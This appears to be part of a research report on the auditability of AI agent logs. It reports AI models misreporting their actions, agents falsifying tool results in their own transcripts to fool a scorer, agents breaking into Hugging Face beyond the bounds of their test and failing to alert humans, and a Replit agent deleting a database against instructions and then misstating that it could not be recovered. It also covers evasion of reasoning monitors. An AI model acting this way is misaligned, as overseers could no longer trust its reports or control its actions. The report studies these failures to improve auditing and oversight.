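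The traffic that Williams and colleagues measured also differs from what most deployers run. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models, and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. The procurement agent would fall outside the sample both because it runs through an API and because it reads contract files for a company.

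### Earlier figures for GPT-5 and o3

OpenAI had published a broader measure in August 2025, in its system card for GPT-5. The company used a monitor that read two models' reasoning in conversations representative of real use and flagged answers that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The flagged share was about 4.8% for o3, an older reasoning model, and about 2.1% for a nearly final version of GPT-5's reasoning model.

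According to the card, o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken or said it had completed tasks when it hadn't. The monitor's other categories included answers in which the model was instructed to cite sources but decided not to, often because it had no relevant source. That was the only category in which GPT-5 did worse than o3.

On an internal set of conversations, the monitor found 84% of the deceptive cases and 81% of its flags were correct, though the share of correct flags may differ in real traffic. Because the graders and categories changed, the fall from 2.1% for GPT-5 to a few tenths of a percent for GPT-5.4 is not evidence of a large improvement.

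### Tests built to provoke false reports

Laboratories also put models in situations where an honest report means admitting failure. They might disable the search tool, ask for a file the model was never given, or set a coding task that is impossible on the available hardware. The rates of false reports in these tests are far higher than in ordinary traffic.

Two of the figures below are second-hand. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for prompts that call for a tool the model doesn't have. A commentary by the company Digital Applied (2026) on the system card for Claude Fable 5 gives the share of coding summaries that were dishonest.

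| Situation | Newer model misreported | Older model misreported | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool unavailable | 1.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | 77.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | OpenAI |
| Summary of coding work | 4.6% (Claude Fable 5) | 65.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Digital Applied |
| Prompt needs a tool the model lacks | 15.2% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 74.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
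| Coding task with an obstacle | 17% (GPT-5) | 47% (o3) | OpenAI |
| Browsing tool broken | 11% (GPT-5) | 61% (o3) | OpenAI |
| Image missing from the question | 9% (GPT-5) | 87% (o3) | OpenAI |

Within each row, the newer model did much better. The rows can't be compared with one another, and they don't show steady progress over time. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared about a year after GPT-5, yet it failed most runs of its search test.

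The tests also count different things. In the search test, a model fails if its final message doesn't mention that search was unavailable. A model that fails may have invented search results or answered from memory. Both mislead a client who thinks the answer is based on a search, but only inventing results is fabrication.

*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that earlier Claude models sometimes wrote out invented tool calls and results as if a shell or a database had run them. A reader can detect this in a well-structured log because it has no matching result entry from the harness. Someone who reads the whole run as plain text could easily mistake the invented result for a real one.

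These percentages should not be treated as forecasts, for several reasons. OpenAI selected its coding tasks because they tend to bring out dishonesty, and ran them without the instructions against deception that its products include. It had also trained GPT-5 on the same kinds of situation, with rewards for admitting failure. Results also depend on the version of a test. OpenAI first reported that Sol failed the search test ten times as often as Astra, but the figures it gave after slightly updating its tests imply a factor of nearly fifty.

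Models can also tell when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. A model that recognises a test of honesty might behave more honestly than usual, so a low failure rate on the test is weaker evidence of honesty in real use than it seems.

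Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports outside tests for strategic deception, including one that gives a model a reason to falsify a log. GPT-5 acted deceptively in 3.4% of runs when its instructions stated a goal in ordinary terms, and in 21% when they added that nothing else mattered. Deployers write such instructions, and a phrase meant to make an agent persistent could also make its reports less honest.

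According to the Astra card, Apollo later tested Astra on a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction. It falsified nothing in 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. But Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples across Apollo's evaluation, depending on the setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates are weak evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere. An ordinary trace would have accurately recorded the false labels as the agent's output, so a reviewer would have had to check them against the data to discover that they were false.

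### What logged reasoning is worth

Most of the detectors above read the model's reasoning, so a deployer might want to log that reasoning too. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5, monitors that could read the reasoning were substantially better at inferring what the model was doing than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers.

Reasoning is a less dependable record in recent models. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about how to think. For reasoning passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. In one example, the researchers asked Astra which official was known as "the masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about something else. Astra answered correctly, but its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, so a log of that run would contain reasoning unrelated to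 the answer.

This happened on instruction, and OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. However, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it reason more briefly, and it then occasionally evaded monitors that saw only its reasoning. Logged reasoning such as "I'll say the tests passed" is strong evidence against the agent, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence in its favour.

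Outsiders usually can't obtain the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with GPT-5.5's instead. A deployer's logs of such a model will presumably lack the raw reasoning too.

Lacking access to the reasoning may matter less for estimating how common misreporting is. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public dataset that users agreed to share their chats in, and estimated misbehaviour rates with and without the reasoning. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

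### What it takes to replay a run

These studies also show what a company has to keep if it wants to test its agents on past work. A model's messages alone aren't enough, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. For about 120,000 internal Codex runs, Williams and colleagues gave the model that simulated the tools four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical call could receive the original result
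- the code as it stood at the time, including files that nobody had yet saved to the shared project
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

Without these aids, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as chance.

A deployer that keeps comparable records could replay its own clients' tasks on a new model before switching to it, and count how often the model misreports. The deployer would learn more from this than from a laboratory's figures for ChatGPT. Across the tracked categories whose real rate changed by at least half between models, replays of ChatGPT traffic predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. The predicted rates can still be far off. For GPT-5.4, the replays predicted that the model would present a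 browser calculation as a search 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, and the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

A log kept under the OpenTelemetry defaults, which leave out arguments and results, would not expose that behaviour. It would show only that the agent used the browser, which would appear to match the claim "I searched for this". If the log kept the arguments, a reader would see that the agent had typed in a sum.

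### What a client could check

OpenAI now runs misalignment monitoring on every use of Astra that involves tools, including use by outside customers. The monitor reads the inputs, the reasoning, the tool calls and their results. The provider therefore examines a fuller record than a deployer is likely to hold, and the deployer cannot edit it. A client benefits only if the provider passes on what it finds. The deployer's record often comes from a framework's own files, and none of the sixteen frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited fully supported outside checking.

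Suppose a firm uses Codex to repair a client's software, and the agent reports "I ran the full test suite and everything passes". The table compares two records of that run. One contains everything OpenAI had for its internal replays. The other, which the firm passes on to its client, is a trace with only the fields that OpenTelemetry captures by default.

| Question | With the full run, reasoning and workspace | With a default trace |
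|---|---|---|
| Did the recorded calls happen, and are any missing? | Partly: changed files can confirm some calls, but a dropped call may leave no sign | No: the client has only the firm's list of tool names and errors |
| Is the recorded result what the tool returned? | Often: someone can run the tests again on the restored code, but not repeat a call to a changing network service | No: the trace contains no results |
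| Does the claim follow from the result? | Yes: a reader can check the test output | No, though a complete trace with no commands at all would contradict the claim |
| Did the model use the result? | Partly: the reasoning may mention it, and replays show how the model tends to behave | No |
| Is the source itself right? | No: the tests may not cover the fault | No |

The client can't settle any of the five questions in the agent's favour from the default trace. The trace would show that the agent used a command tool, perhaps nine times without an error, but not whether any of those commands ran the tests. An error-free call also doesn't mean the tests passed, since a harness may record that a command ran normally even when the tests failed.

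Turning on logging of tool call arguments and results would help the most. The client could then see which tests ran and what they printed, and could easily spot a false claim about them. The client would still have to trust the firm to keep a true and complete log. A simpler way to check this particular claim is for the client, which owns the software, to run the tests itself.

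## Incidents in which the logs were the evidence

After an incident, investigators have only the records kept at the time. In 2025, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot left gaps in customers' audit logs, and most customers had no way of knowing. In July 2026, several teams reconstructed an attack by AI agents from records that each covered only part of it.

### File accesses missing from Copilot's audit log

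Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read and summarise a company's files for its employees. Each time it does so, the company's audit log should record that Copilot accessed the file on the employee's behalf. On 4 July 2025, a researcher at Pistachio, which sells security training and monitoring, noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without leaving a log entry. The researcher found this by chance while testing a product that relied on the log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, users could also cause the omission on purpose for any file.

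Microsoft began changing Copilot's behaviour within a week of the report. On 2 August it told the researcher that the full fix would arrive on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important", which is below "critical", and did not give it a CVE number, which companies use to list software flaws publicly. On 14 August it said it had no plans to tell customers.

This account of Microsoft's position comes only from the researcher. The company first said that it issues CVE numbers when customers have to act to stay protected, and that this fix would reach them automatically. It later pointed to the flaw's rating of "important". The researcher concedes that withholding a number from a flaw with that rating fits Microsoft's policy, but objects that customers needed to know about it. Some of them rely on the log to meet HIPAA requirements, and others use it as evidence in lawsuits.

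Microsoft's first reason is weak for a flaw in a log. An automatic fix is enough when a flaw only exposes customers to future attacks, but this fix could not restore entries that Copilot had never written, and nothing in the log marks where they should be. Suppose a company finds in September that someone leaked a payroll file in June. It searches the log, sees no access through Copilot, and rules Copilot out. Only a notice from Microsoft could have warned the company that the log might be incomplete. The entries that do exist are still good evidence, because the flaw did not create false ones.

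Nobody has published a count of the missing entries. The researcher argues that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 probably has an incomplete log, because the omission could happen by chance. That suspicion is fair, but one person's tests aren't enough to estimate how often entries were omitted. In an update, Pistachio adds that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier, so the gaps may go back a long way.

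### Which component should write the entry

The log lists Copilot's reads as interactions with Copilot, separately from files that employees open themselves. The researcher thinks this is right, because an entry showing the employee opening the file directly would be misleading. The cause of the flaw hasn't been explained publicly in detail, but the pattern suggests that the entry depended on how the conversation went, not just on whether Copilot had received the file's contents.

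A designer could give the job to several components, and each has a different view of the read:

| Component that writes the entry | What it can record | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | The employee's request and the files consulted for it | Any read that the assistant fails to report |
| The file store | Each file it hands over, and to which account | Reads from copies held elsewhere; the reason for the request |
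| A search index that holds copies of the files | The passages it returns | Files that the assistant opens directly |

It is safest for the component that releases the contents to write the log. It can write the entry first, name both the assistant and the employee, and release nothing if the write fails. The assistant can then add its own entry under a shared identifier, so that a program can compare the two logs and report any read that appears in only one. The drawback is that a fault in the logging system would also stop people from working.

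This arrangement would catch accidental gaps, but it would not give a customer an independent record, because Microsoft runs the assistant, the store and the index.

### Two companies investigating one attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, and had meant to keep them off the open internet.

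Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder's actions in some detail, but the company did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI held the agents' transcripts but had not yet connected them with the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

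OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations converged on 20 July. An alert the day before had led OpenAI's staff to examine an ExploitGym run, and they found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its investigation.

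Hugging Face's logs showed an attack by an unknown party, while OpenAI's showed agents behaving badly towards an outside company. Matching details in the two sets of logs linked the attack to the agents within a day of the alert. The companies did not need to trust each other's logging to make this connection, because neither could have written the other's entries.

A third team then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. The agents had communicated through an improvised message board on one of OpenAI's internal servers, and its contents became a second record of the same events.

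| Investigator | Main records | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its platform logs, and logs recovered from the agents' sandboxes | Which model ran the agents, until OpenAI identified it |
| OpenAI | Agent transcripts, security alerts, the message board, files left on an outside service | Parts of transcripts lost when the agents' environments reset |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board | Direct access to OpenAI's systems; the main model; exact times for each action |

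### What the figure of 17,600 actions counts

News coverage has repeated the figure of roughly 17,600 actions by the agents. In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face reported more than 17,000 recorded events and described them as the full log of the attacker's actions, but in the same sentence it referred to "tens of thousands of automated actions".

The company's later timeline is more careful. Its summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, describes the figure as the number of actions Hugging Face could recover by matching logs from the agents' sandboxes with its own platform logs. The company had deciphered most, but not all, of the payloads. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, added up the timeline's daily totals and got 17,613.

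The number is therefore a reliable count of the recovered actions and a minimum for how many the agents took. Not all of the recovered actions took place inside Hugging Face. Dubach notes that the first dates from 9 July, two days before the agents entered the production systems.

A partial log is weak evidence that agents left something alone. Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets, but the strength of that finding depends on how much evidence it had. It also reported that it had verified its published packages as clean. This can be a stronger finding, because investigators can compare a package with a known good copy even if the log is incomplete.

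### Alerts that came before the attack

OpenAI had useful records well before July. It says that in late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

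On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the server that held the board. The responders took the server offline and preserved its storage. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents set up the new board the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

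More detailed logging would probably not have helped much here. Staff had enough information in June to identify the test and the message board, but they seem to have lacked a rule requiring someone to stop the run or tell a person with the authority to stop it. OpenAI also could not count on the agents to report one another. A search of the transcripts found three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

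### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

OpenAI first gave the outside investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much of the attack these covered, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. A more thorough search by OpenAI raised that to six.

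OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It then used a simpler search rule, collecting every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. This search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. With the larger collection, the investigators traced 93 of 100 new messages to the exact action that created them and six more to a likely author, but found no author for the remaining message.

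From this they estimate that the collection includes the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, but only a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Most transcripts are missing short stretches, partly because an agent's environment sometimes reset and erased its recent history. In two of the traced cases, the agent later came across its own messages and did not remember sending them.

This is a practical version of the completeness check that Zhao's theory requires. The system that recorded transcripts did not write the message board, so a message without a matching transcript revealed a gap in the transcripts. The test can't detect an agent that took part without posting. The investigators also relied on OpenAI for both records and for its attestation that the transcripts were unredacted. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, when agents already had administrator access to the cluster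 it ran on. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletions in the transcripts they had and think later tampering was unlikely, but they can't rule it out.

The fuller collection changed the findings as well as the percentages. An early search for deception in the smaller set had missed that agents were falsifying the results of tool calls, and the investigators learned of it only on their third visit. A client who receives a selection of traces from a deployer should therefore ask what rule was used to select them and whether anyone has measured what the selection leaves out.

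### Agents that falsified their own traces

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain a tool call that an agent had tampered with. In one, the recorded command should have printed REAL, but the recorded result is SPOOFTEST, and that command never ran.

The agents in this real incident created the false entries themselves, whereas in Dai and colleagues' experiments researchers planted them. This affected the transcripts that investigators later relied on. The entries would have misled a reader who trusts the tool results in a trace and doubts the model's own words.

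The agents' motive makes this more troubling for anyone who plans to audit traces, because an agent that expects an audit and badly wants to pass it has a reason to falsify the evidence. The agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, although OpenAI did not use such a scorer. At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases that the investigators saw, the stated aim was always to fool the scorer, never people.

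All the tampering that Wijk and colleagues found consisted of small, easily recognised tests. They warn that more skilful tampering would be harder to find, and they know their search missed some cases. But they saw no sign of intermediate attempts, which they would expect if agents had progressed to skilful tampering.

Some agents edited or deleted log files they could reach from inside their environments. This did not affect the transcripts that investigators received, because a separate mechanism recorded those. The separation protected existing entries but could not stop a false result from entering the record, a weakness that Dai and colleagues had also found in their proxy's log.

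### Models as readers of the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so people could read only small parts of them. Hugging Face had models analyse its log of the attack. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and estimates that the work took hours instead of the usual days. An auditor who expects to examine such material should have a suitable model ready.

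Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber safeguards switched off, to write well over a thousand pages of analysis. They spent about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided. One of the model's agents overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed any.

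In one episode, an agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". The transcript showed that this description was false, because it recorded what the agent was doing when it wrote those words. But the model that reviewed the transcript did not state explicitly that the submission was malicious and deceptive. A second model then suggested that the first had, if anything, made the episode sound too serious, since other agents on the message board had approved it. The human investigators relied on the transcript and rejected both models' readings.

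If they had received only the model's summary, they would probably have got a much milder account of what happened. A reviewing model is particularly at risk of adopting the viewpoint of the agent under review when the trace is long, because almost everything in the trace is written from that viewpoint.

### Why the agents attacked

The accounts differ somewhat on the agents' aim. Hugging Face's timeline, as Schneier quotes it, describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat by an agent that had inferred the site might hold the test's reference solutions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also reports that the agents expected to find solutions on the site.

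Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents cared more about how the test was scored than about its answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and had already worked out the expected answer by another route. What they lacked was a way to make that answer look legitimate to the scorer they imagined. A model labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

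| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to pick a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

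The disagreement is smaller than it appears, since most agents mentioned both aims. It also reflects what each party could see. An agent that downloads a private archive of test runs leaves the same entry in Hugging Face's log whether it is looking for the answers or for clues about the scoring. Choosing between those explanations depends on the agents' reasoning, which is fairly good evidence here. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, and a dedicated search found no disguise. Dubach reports that a later edit, apparently to Hugging Face's account, replaced a stronger statement about answer keys with one about apparent connections.

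The accounts also differ in smaller ways. According to OpenAI's report, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues report that an agent found two working ones that day. These may be different counts of one discovery. The transcripts show that about 700 agents took part in the attack, out of roughly 1,200 on the message board. The quoted timeline refers only to "the agent", so someone who read Hugging Face's account alone could easily picture a single intruder.

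### A database that could be restored after all

A log of an agent's actions can't always show whether the agent's claims are true. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin wrote in public posts that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent also told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

A trace could confirm the deletion, because the agent performed it. The claim about recovery concerned the platform, so even a perfect record of the agent's commands would not have settled it. Restoring the data refuted the claim. Anyone who accepted the agent's account of the damage, and read the log only to find out how it happened, might have given up on data that was still there.

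### From single cases to rates

These incidents show that, outside the laboratory, audit logs can lack entries without anyone noticing and agents can falsify their own traces. They also give some idea of how useful a second record can be, since the attackers were identified by matching two companies' records.

These cases are very weak evidence of how often such incidents happen, because the public hears of one only when somebody notices it and decides to publish. The Copilot flaw came to light because a researcher happened to be testing against the log, and Microsoft would not have announced it.

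The 7% of transcripts with falsified tool calls is not a rate that applies to a procurement agent, because it comes from test conditions that few deployers would recreate on purpose. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and the transcripts come from those that found the message board, where other agents were sharing tools for tampering. Most ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way.

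To produce better figures, companies would need to record incidents by a common rule, along with the number of runs in which one could have occurred. METR has asked for part of this. According to The Decoder, it wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

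## What laws, standards and privacy rules ask of agent logs

The EU AI Act will require some logging, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and most office agents fall outside that class. For the rest, how good a log needs to be depends more on technical standards, customers' contracts and rules of evidence. Data protection law also limits how much a company may keep.

### The EU AI Act's logging articles

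Article 12 is about design. Providers, the companies that put high-risk systems on the market, must build them so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the recorded events have to be relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
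- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. These systems must log when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that other providers must decide what to record based on their risk assessment and the system's purpose. One provider might log every tool result in full and another only tool names, and both could argue that they comply.

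Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6), set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, places the same duty on deployers. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control. If an agent runs on the provider's platform and the deployer cannot export its traces, the deployer seems to have no duty under Article 26(6) to obtain them. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can override the six-month minimum.

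None of the three articles requires a hash chain, a check for missing entries or a record from a second writer, so a deployer could probably comply with a log that only its own harness writes. As Zhao's theory implies, a duty to record events does not establish whether any particular claim about them is true.

### When the duties start, and which agents they leave out

The logging duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

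| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III | Employment, education, migration, access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, section A | Medical devices, lifts, toys | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt under Article 111(2) until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

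The amendment also took machinery out of the full high-risk regime. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add equivalent requirements, including those on logs, to the machinery rules. These requirements should apply by 2 August 2028.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or on the product that contains it. Annex III does not list agents that read contracts between companies, repair software or draft emails. The same model and harness would probably count as high-risk if the deployer used them to rank job applicants or assess a person's credit. Article 6(3) exempts some listed uses when the system only does narrow procedural or preparatory work, but never when it profiles people. The procurement agent's client therefore can't rely on the Act to get a log and would have to ask for one in its contract with the deployer.

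### Standards still in draft

Two draft standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical content, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects that content to the Act. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU has officially listed a European standard, authorities assume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity.

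ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, has been in its final voting stage since 28 August 2026, according to Zhao. Its abstract describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. CEN-CENELEC's entry for the European adoption, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), lists a forecast publication date of June 2027.

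The other draft went out for formal comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC forecasts its publication on 30 May 2027 (*prEN 18229-1*). If that date holds, providers will have about six months to apply the standard before the first duties begin.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two relevant drafts in 2026, but neither is a logging standard. AI 300-1 provides templates for publicly documenting datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to future work. Zhao points out that a company therefore has no set field for describing an approval gate, the control that determines whether an agent's proposed action goes ahead. AI 200-2, which covers the evaluation of AI systems, warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. This is relevant to a deployer that publishes a test score alongside its logs.

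The IETF drafts deal with agents more directly. The AI Identity Management System (AIMS) is a working-group draft from September 2026 on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act. It requires audit records to be tamper-evident and to contain at least seven specified fields. As Zhao notes, these fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. OWASP, a software security non-profit, asks for those details in its guidance on agents. AIMS also states that a user's click in the agent's own interface doesn't by itself count as authorization.

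Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft has the user's side, the agent and the outside service keep separate records. It is an individual proposal that expires on 19 November 2026 unless someone renews it. An auditing service separate from the agent signs the records and registers them in a transparency log, a public or shared append-only log that issues receipts showing that a record existed at a certain time. The draft relies on attestation to tie a record to the software and configuration that produced it.

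| Document | Binding? | Integrity | Completeness | Record from another party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Yes, for high-risk systems from the new dates | Not mentioned | Only events relevant to the three purposes | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | No | Not mentioned in the abstract | Not mentioned in the abstract | Not mentioned in the abstract |
| prEN 18229-1 | No, but may give a presumption of conformity | Not mentioned in the public summary | Not mentioned in the public summary | Not mentioned in the public summary |
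| NIST AI 300-1 and AI 200-2 | No | Outside their subject | Outside their subject | Outside their subject |
| AIMS | No | Required of software that follows the draft | Minimum fields, which cannot reveal a missing entry | Zhao proposes adding one |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft | No | Yes, through signatures and the transparency log | Partly, by comparing separate records | Yes |

Only one document in the table clearly calls for an independent record, and it has the least official standing. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that its design doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if one operator controls every role and falsifies all the records.

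### The Singapore Consensus and private certification

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May of researchers, AI developers and government institutes. It has no legal force. Its companion report on agents, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), makes auditability one of ten principles and divides the work as follows:

- *Agent developers* build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. They also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
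- *Deployers* adapt the logging to their own use, make the log tamper-evident, protect it, and set up alerts that draw on it.
- *Whoever runs the orchestration layer*, the software that coordinates several agents, keeps the records consistent across agents and organisations.

This is much more specific than Article 12, and a log that followed it would let a reviewer check most claims about what an agent did. But Bengio and colleagues also want reasoning traces to include the influence of retrieved information on the agent's decisions, which is more than a log can reliably show. A harness can store what the model wrote about that influence, but the substitution experiments show that a model can cite a passage that did not produce its answer.

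Bengio and colleagues also conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are "automatic, tamper-evident, and comprehensive enough" to reconstruct an agent's decisions. This describes where the rules are heading more than what the law now requires. Article 12, their most explicit example, requires automatic recording but does not mention tamper-evidence. Another example is advice from China's national computer emergency centre, which recommends but does not require complete operational logs for the open-source agent OpenClaw.

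Private certification may reach ordinary business agents sooner. AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched it in 2025 and links certification to insurance. It requires logging of what the system does and produces, so that people can investigate incidents and audit the system. Clients can require certification in their contracts. A certificate is useful evidence that an outsider has examined the deployer's controls, but not that the log of a particular run is complete.

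Insurance gives deployers another reason to keep logs. A policyholder generally has to show that a loss happened and that the policy covers it. If a client loses money because an agent missed a renewal clause, the log may be the main evidence of whether the error came from the agent, an employee or an outdated file.

### Agent records in court

American courts have often held that a record is not hearsay if a machine produced it without human input, because they generally treat hearsay as something a person says. The question is then whether the record is authentic and reliable. Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can authenticate such a record by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) does the same for copies of electronic data, which experts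 usually verify by comparing hashes.

These rules make it fairly easy to get a log admitted, but admission doesn't guarantee that the log is accurate or complete. If the other side knows about gaps in the log, it can argue that the log deserves little weight.

A proposed Rule 707 would apply the standard for expert testimony to machine output that a party offers without an expert, if the output is the kind of conclusion that would normally need one. The party would have to show that the output is based on sufficient data and on reliable methods that were reliably applied. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. Under the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

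The proposal would probably affect parts of a trace differently. An entry showing that `read_file` ran at 10:02 records an event and needs no expert opinion. The agent's conclusion that three contracts renew automatically is closer to what a lawyer might testify to, so a court might require evidence, beyond the log of its file reads, that the agent interprets contracts reliably.

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, which can lead them to trust machine records too readily. The Post Office used figures from its accounting software, Horizon, to help convict hundreds of people who ran its branches, and the software turned out to have serious faults. A defendant who can't inspect a system will struggle to find evidence that it was faulty, and a deployer's client may have the same difficulty with an agent's log.

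### Reasons not to keep everything

An auditor would ideally have the full text of every tool result, but that text may contain almost anything the agent was allowed to open. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that audit records reveal a lot about users, their intentions and the data an agent processes, including material under contractual confidentiality. The procurement agent's log could contain the names of signatories, bank details and prices that a supplier disclosed on condition that nobody copied them.

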